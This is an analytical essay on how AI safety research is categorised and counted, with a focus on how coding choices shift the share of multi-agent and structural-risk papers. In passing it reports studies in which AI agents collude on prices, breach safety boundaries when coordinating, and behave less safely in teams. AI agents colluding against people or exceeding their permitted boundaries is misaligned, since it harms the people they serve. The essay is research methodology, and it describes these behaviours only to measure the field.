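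How much credit a single/single study deserves for multi/multi safety therefore depends on a forecast that well-informed people dispute. Coders can classify the study without settling that dispute if they record the structure it tested and separately note any use in other cells that the paper explains. Readers who share Christiano's view can then combine the two records, while those who share Critch's can keep them separate.

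### Numbers of agents and kinds of failure

The cells are less useful for counting research by threat model because they do not each correspond to a particular kind of harm. Even in the report that introduced them, Critch and Krueger list risks separately, and the research that addresses a given risk is spread across the cells.

For instance, they place methods for handing control from a machine back to people in single/single. They suggest that training many people for such handovers might also keep humans involved in the economy, which would help against the gradual displacement of people by AI, a structural risk. They class methods that let several institutions share control of one system, such as requiring a password from each, as multi/single. These methods are partly meant to give laboratories less reason to race, which is another structural risk.

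Research on preventing people from modifying a released system falls in the multi/multi cell, but one of the dangers it addresses is misuse by a malicious developer. Someone classifying papers who used the multi/multi cell to measure structural risk would therefore include some research on misuse and leave out some research on racing.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts risks by how an interaction goes wrong (miscoordination, conflict or collusion) instead of by how many parties take part. For example, two self-driving taxis from rival firms might meet on a narrow bridge. If their only goal is to cross safely but they misread each other's signals and collide, they have miscoordinated. If each tries to force the other to reverse, they are in conflict. If the two firms' taxis learn to raise their fares together, they are colluding. All three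 cases involve more than one owner and more than one machine, so they are all multi/multi. Miscoordination can also occur in other cells, such as single/multi, when one warehouse's robots block each other's way.

Critch and Krueger noticed the same variety within a single cell. In their introduction to single/multi delegation, they worry that large numbers of machines might coordinate badly and waste resources or cause pollution. They also worry that the machines might coordinate unexpectedly well and become able to bargain collectively with states or powerful companies. The first danger resembles miscoordination and the second resembles collusion, but counting humans and AI systems would not distinguish them.

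The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. Critch thought the most helpful work in multi-agent reinforcement learning was probably research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since it could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of AI systems. He warned that the same work might make it easier for machines to collude in ways that harm people. Counting studies by cell would add this work to the multi-agent safety total without showing which failure it reduces or which it might encourage.

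The 2025 categories are closer to threat models than the cells are, but they cover less and take more judgement to apply. They leave out interpretability research on a single model and structural risks like the one in the submarine example. Coders also have to decide what the agents' goals are, which is not always clear from the experiments. Two agents trained with the same scoring rule may learn to pursue different things. Research on bargaining can belong to two categories, because a deal that ends a conflict between two agents may be collusion against everybody else.

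Coders would probably agree more often on the number of agents in an experiment than on the type of failure, but readers would learn more about the harm from the type of failure. If coders recorded the two separately, a study of the warehouse robots would be labeled single/multi and miscoordination, and a simulation of pricing agents would be labeled zero/multi and collusion.

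## How far coding choices move the count of multi-agent and structural work

Three counts of AI safety papers have a category for multi-agent safety, and each has few or no papers in it. In 2024, IAPS found none among 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The LessWrong tracker of machine-learning conferences lists 45 among 2,328 safety papers, and Silva lists 19 among 2,182. The counts cover different papers and follow different rules, and the numbers are so small that a minor change in either can alter them a lot. This weakens the support they seem to give to the complaint that researchers neglect the risks from interacting systems.

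The table compares the closest matching categories. Percentages are shares of the safety papers in each collection.

| | Three AI companies, 2022 to July 2024 | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 80 | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 9 (11%) | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
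| Control | 0 | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Governance and strategy | Out of scope | 34 (1.5%) | 27 (1.2%) |

### Why the company count was zero

IAPS included a paper if one of the companies had published it on its website, or if the first author worked there and the title contained certain safety-related words. Reviewers then read the title and abstract and chose the best fit among 11 categories.

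This procedure left out work that the reviewers knew about. DeepMind had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" and had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among agents, but the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search words. Other papers were excluded because the first author worked elsewhere or because DeepMind's website didn't link to them. IAPS therefore warned that its count of zero understated how much the companies were doing about multi-agent risks.

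Its report cites four relevant papers from the right period that DeepMind employees wrote or co-wrote. Adding them all would give multi-agent safety 4 of 84 papers, or 4.8 per cent, and move it from joint last to fifth among the 11 categories. This estimate is generous, because some of the four may fit another category better and looser rules would also have let in more papers on other subjects. Still, it is hard to be confident that a category is empty when four papers would move it to the middle of the list.

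Zero out of 80 would not be surprising even if the companies had the same priorities as everyone else. If each paper had a 1.9 per cent chance of being about multi-agent safety, as in the tracker, the expected number would be 1.5, and the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.019)^80 ≈ 0.21

At Silva's rate of 0.9 per cent, the chance would be about one half. The company count is therefore weak evidence that these companies did less multi-agent work than researchers who publish at conferences.

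*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an update of the 2024 count. It uses a language model to sort 1,178 safety and reliability papers, from five companies and six American universities up to March 2025, into eight categories. Its "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety" category is wider than the one in the 2024 count because it also covers single agents that act on their own. Even so, the paper describes such research as "notably absent" at the companies.

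That makes the earlier result more credible, but the newer collection also has a gap. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned terms such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They would have missed a study of game-playing agents that used none of these terms, however relevant it was to cooperation or conflict.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which is more recent than either count, tested whether teams of Claude models behave as safely as a single model. The Anthropic Fellows Program supported the researchers. Under the 2024 rules, the paper would count as company research only if Anthropic put it on its website or the first author listed Anthropic as an employer. A rule based on who funded the research would include it.

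### Two codebooks for nearly the same papers

The two conference counts are easier to compare because both cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For 2020 to 2025, the tracker has 41,114 accepted papers from these conferences and Silva has 40,885. The totals match exactly in three of the six years. All 17 of the tracker's subfields are among Silva's 19.

Silva's collection includes seven conferences that the tracker's does not, while the tracker's also covers 2019 and 2026. The year 2026 matters most because it accounts for 999 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers, and NeurIPS had not yet taken place.

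A rough calculation can separate the effect of the extra years from the effect of the codebook. If the tracker's multi-agent papers were spread over the years like its other safety papers, about 26 of the 45 would date from 2020 to 2025, compared with Silva's 19 for the same period. For dangerous-capability evaluations, the same assumption gives about 31 of the 55, compared with Silva's 11.

On that assumption, the extra years explain about three-quarters of the gap in multi-agent papers and just over half of the gap in capability evaluations. They would explain more if these subfields grew faster than the rest of safety research, which is quite possible. The tracker's labels are public, so anyone could replace the assumption with the actual years.

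The remaining difference must come from the codebooks or from how the language models applied them, because the seven extra conferences could only have raised Silva's numbers. One likely reason is that Silva removed nearly a third of the candidate safety papers because safety was only a minor part of them. The tracker also scores how central safety is to a paper, on a seven-point scale, but only for papers it has already counted.

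Another likely reason is that Silva has two subfields that the tracker lacks: evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, and auditing, with 13. A paper that tests whether chatbots give dangerous advice could go under harm evaluations in Silva and dangerous capabilities in the tracker. Merging Silva's three evaluation subfields gives 115 papers, or 5.3 per cent, more than twice the tracker's share for dangerous capabilities. The merged group is too broad for a count of dangerous capabilities, since it includes tests for biased output, but its size shows how much the count depends on where a scheme sets the boundaries between labels.

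These differences affect one of Silva's main conclusions, that peer-reviewed safety research hardly deals with the catastrophic risks used to justify it. Silva bases this on four subfields (control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk) that together have only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. The same subfields have 101 papers in the tracker, or 4.3 per cent, which is still a small share but more than three times as large.

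Other schemes define the multi-agent category differently. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* includes in it mechanism design (writing rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome), cooperative AI, and pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve people with different values. A coder using another scheme could easily put pluralistic alignment under alignment training. *The Guardrail*, a website that sorts new safety preprints, has ten main areas that include agent safety but not multi-agent safety. A chart of those areas would show no multi-agent work, even if some of the site's 52 narrower tags covered it.

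### What a kappa of 0.83 covers

Silva's two language models sorted 363 papers into groups of subfields with good agreement (a kappa of 0.83). This shows that they applied the codebook similarly, but the codebook could still be wrong. If its definitions led both models to put papers about colluding agents under red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), kappa would stay high and the multi-agent total would be too low.

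The test is even less informative about the multi-agent label because it compared groups of subfields, not single ones. Silva grouped multi-agent safety with scalable oversight, which is research on supervising systems that people cannot easily check. If one model had labelled a paper as multi-agent safety and the other had labelled it as scalable oversight, the test would have recorded agreement.

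The sample probably contained almost no multi-agent papers. It had 100 safety papers drawn at random from about 3,170 candidates, and only 19 of those candidates were ultimately classified as multi-agent safety. The expected number in the sample was therefore 0.6, and the chance that it had none was slightly better than even.

Comparing the tracker with Silva's study is a better test of the label, but not a fully independent one, because both used DeepSeek language models, which may make the same mistakes. It would be more useful for specialists to read every paper labelled multi-agent in either count, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a low error rate in large categories can greatly change the total for a small one. If one in a hundred of the tracker's other 2,283 safety papers belonged under multi-agent safety, the correct total would be about 68 instead of 45.

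### From 1.9 to 6.2 per cent

The tracker can also show how much the result depends on which papers count as multi-agent or structural work. The calculation below changes only that criterion and keeps the collection, the labels and the denominator of 2,328 safety papers fixed.

| What qualifies | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Also governance and strategy | 79 | 3.4% |
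| Also a tenth of interpretability papers (hypothetical) | About 145 | 6.2% |

The second row adds 26 papers on policy and governance and eight on strategy and forecasting, because many remedies for structural risk are institutional. This is crude, since some of the governance papers may address misuse and some of the multi-agent papers may not be structural. The 3.4 per cent is the share of papers in subfields where structural work is likely to be found, and the share that actually addresses structural risk could be lower or higher.

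The last row assumes that a tenth of interpretability papers serve structural risk, a share nobody has measured. The assumption has some basis, since Critch thought the most important use of interpretability might be to help institutions that depend on AI understand one another. But most interpretability papers don't mention this use, and a strict coder might count hardly any of them.

Interpretability is so large that this guess affects the total more than anything the tracker measured. A tenth of its papers is 66, more than all the multi-agent papers. If coders split those 66 equally between misalignment and structural risk, the total would fall from 6.2 to 4.8 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, they would have to count nearly a quarter of all interpretability papers in full towards structural risk. Counting every one would give 31.6 per cent but make the category nearly useless.

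A language model probably couldn't settle how many interpretability papers should count as work on structural risk. The tracker's team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but observed that language models judge this poorly and that even human judgements can contradict each other. Judging whether a result will help against structural risk is similar, because it also requires predicting what other people will do with the research.

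A critic who says that safety research neglects structural risk could cite 1.9 per cent, and a defender could cite 6.2 per cent, even if they agreed on what every paper contains. Either figure is a small minority of the research at these conferences.

### Papers that these counts miss

Some multi-agent research goes uncounted because each paper gets only one label. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) compares how AI systems handle harmful requests in three settings: a single agent, a principal agent that may hand the work to a subordinate, and the same pair with tools for the subordinate. It attributes the danger to delegation itself, which can cause trouble even when each agent is aligned on its own. A coder could label the paper misalignment because of its title, misuse because its tests involve harmful requests, or multi-agent risk because of the role of delegation.

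*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) is even easier to miss in a count of multi-agent work. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and work with other agents. The paper found that coordination among agents led to more violations of safety boundaries, especially in information sharing and resource use. In every harness tested, more than half of the agents committed some violation. But coordination is only one of the paper's several research questions, so a coder who had to choose one label could reasonably file it under evaluations.

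Silva's model could record a second subfield for each paper, but the published totals use only the first. Counting the second as well would take little effort and would show how much multi-agent work the totals miss.

Multi-agent work makes up a larger share when each paper can have more labels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allowed up to three risks per paper and gave a multi-agent label to between 3.7 and 7.8 per cent of their safety papers, depending on how many papers received more than one such label. That is roughly two to four times the tracker's share. The extra labels explain only part of the difference, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sources included the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both take a particular interest in how AI systems interact.

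The choice of denominator can have an even larger effect. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, multi-agent safety is the main subject of nine benchmarks, or 22 per cent of the core set. The figure is high partly because the collection contains only tests for AI agents, where interaction is an obvious subject. It is also little guide to whether the tests are adequate. None of the benchmarks checked how a failure spreads from one agent to the next or gave groups of agents open-ended authority in a live environment.

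The conference counts also leave out research that appears elsewhere. EuroSafeAI Lab, for example, lists GT-HarmBench as a 2026 preprint. The benchmark tested 15 leading language models in 2,009 scenarios based on classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models reached the best outcome for the group in 62 per cent of cases overall, but in only 44 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma cases. This is plainly multi-agent safety research, but neither count would include it unless one of the conferences covered accepted it.

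Researchers in game theory and economics also publish in venues that neither conference count covers, such as AAMAS, the leading conference on multi-agent systems, and the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation. Economists often publish in journals, which both counts exclude. IAPS gives apparent collusion between fairly simple fuel-pricing algorithms as one real-world example of multi-agent risk, and this is a natural subject for an economist. Policy researchers who study arms races or treaties are more likely to write for think tanks and law reviews than for NeurIPS.

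Counting all work in fields such as game theory and multi-agent learning would be a mistake. Most game theory has nothing to do with AI, and much research on groups of learning agents aims to improve their performance, not their safety. A wider count would need to apply the same test of relevance to every field. Until someone does this, the amount of relevant work outside the conferences is unknown.

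### Neglect and growth

The conference counts support a narrow claim that multi-agent safety is neglected. Papers mainly about it make up roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the safety papers at large AI conferences, and interpretability has 15 to 40 times as many. Two codebooks produced results in these ranges, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one set of definitions.

It is harder to argue from these numbers that researchers prefer to study a single misaligned system, because the subfields that deal most directly with such a system are even smaller than multi-agent safety. The tracker has 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control, compared with 45 on multi-agent safety. Silva has 14 on scheming and deception and two on control, compared with 19 on multi-agent safety.

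A critic could reply that interpretability and alignment training, which account for nearly half of the tracker's safety papers, also focus on single systems. That seems true of most of this work, so the disagreement is about whether methods for one system also protect groups. *Aligning AI Teams* found that the good behaviour instilled in one model doesn't automatically carry over to a team of the same models. One reason appeared to be diffusion of responsibility, as when each member of a group assumes someone else will raise the alarm. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document restored the single model's behaviour. The study tested only Claude models, but it is a reason not to count every alignment paper as helping with multi-agent risk.

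The counts support much weaker conclusions about structural risk. IAPS deliberately excluded governance, and a low conference count mainly shows that machine-learning researchers rarely write about institutions and incentives at their own conferences.

The counts don't establish a trend either. The shares rise from 0 to 0.9 to 1.9 per cent across collections that end in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but the sources and codebooks also changed, and either change could have produced the rise.

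The number of multi-agent papers has almost certainly grown, because safety research as a whole has grown fast. About 91 per cent of the tracker's safety papers date from 2024 or later. *Delegated Misalignment* describes a growing literature on multi-agent safety, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports rapid growth in benchmarks for it. Neither paper shows whether multi-agent work has grown faster than other safety research.

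The number of multi-agent safety papers can grow without any change in researchers' priorities. If these papers had made up 1.9 per cent of the tracker's safety papers every year, there would have been about two in 2023 and 19 in 2026, a nearly tenfold increase.

The tracker's public labels would allow a better test, because the tracker applies one codebook to the same three conferences every year. The early years would still be of little use, because there were only 101 safety papers in 2023 and one paper more or less would move the multi-agent share by about a percentage point. To be convincing, a trend would have to show up between 2024 and 2026.
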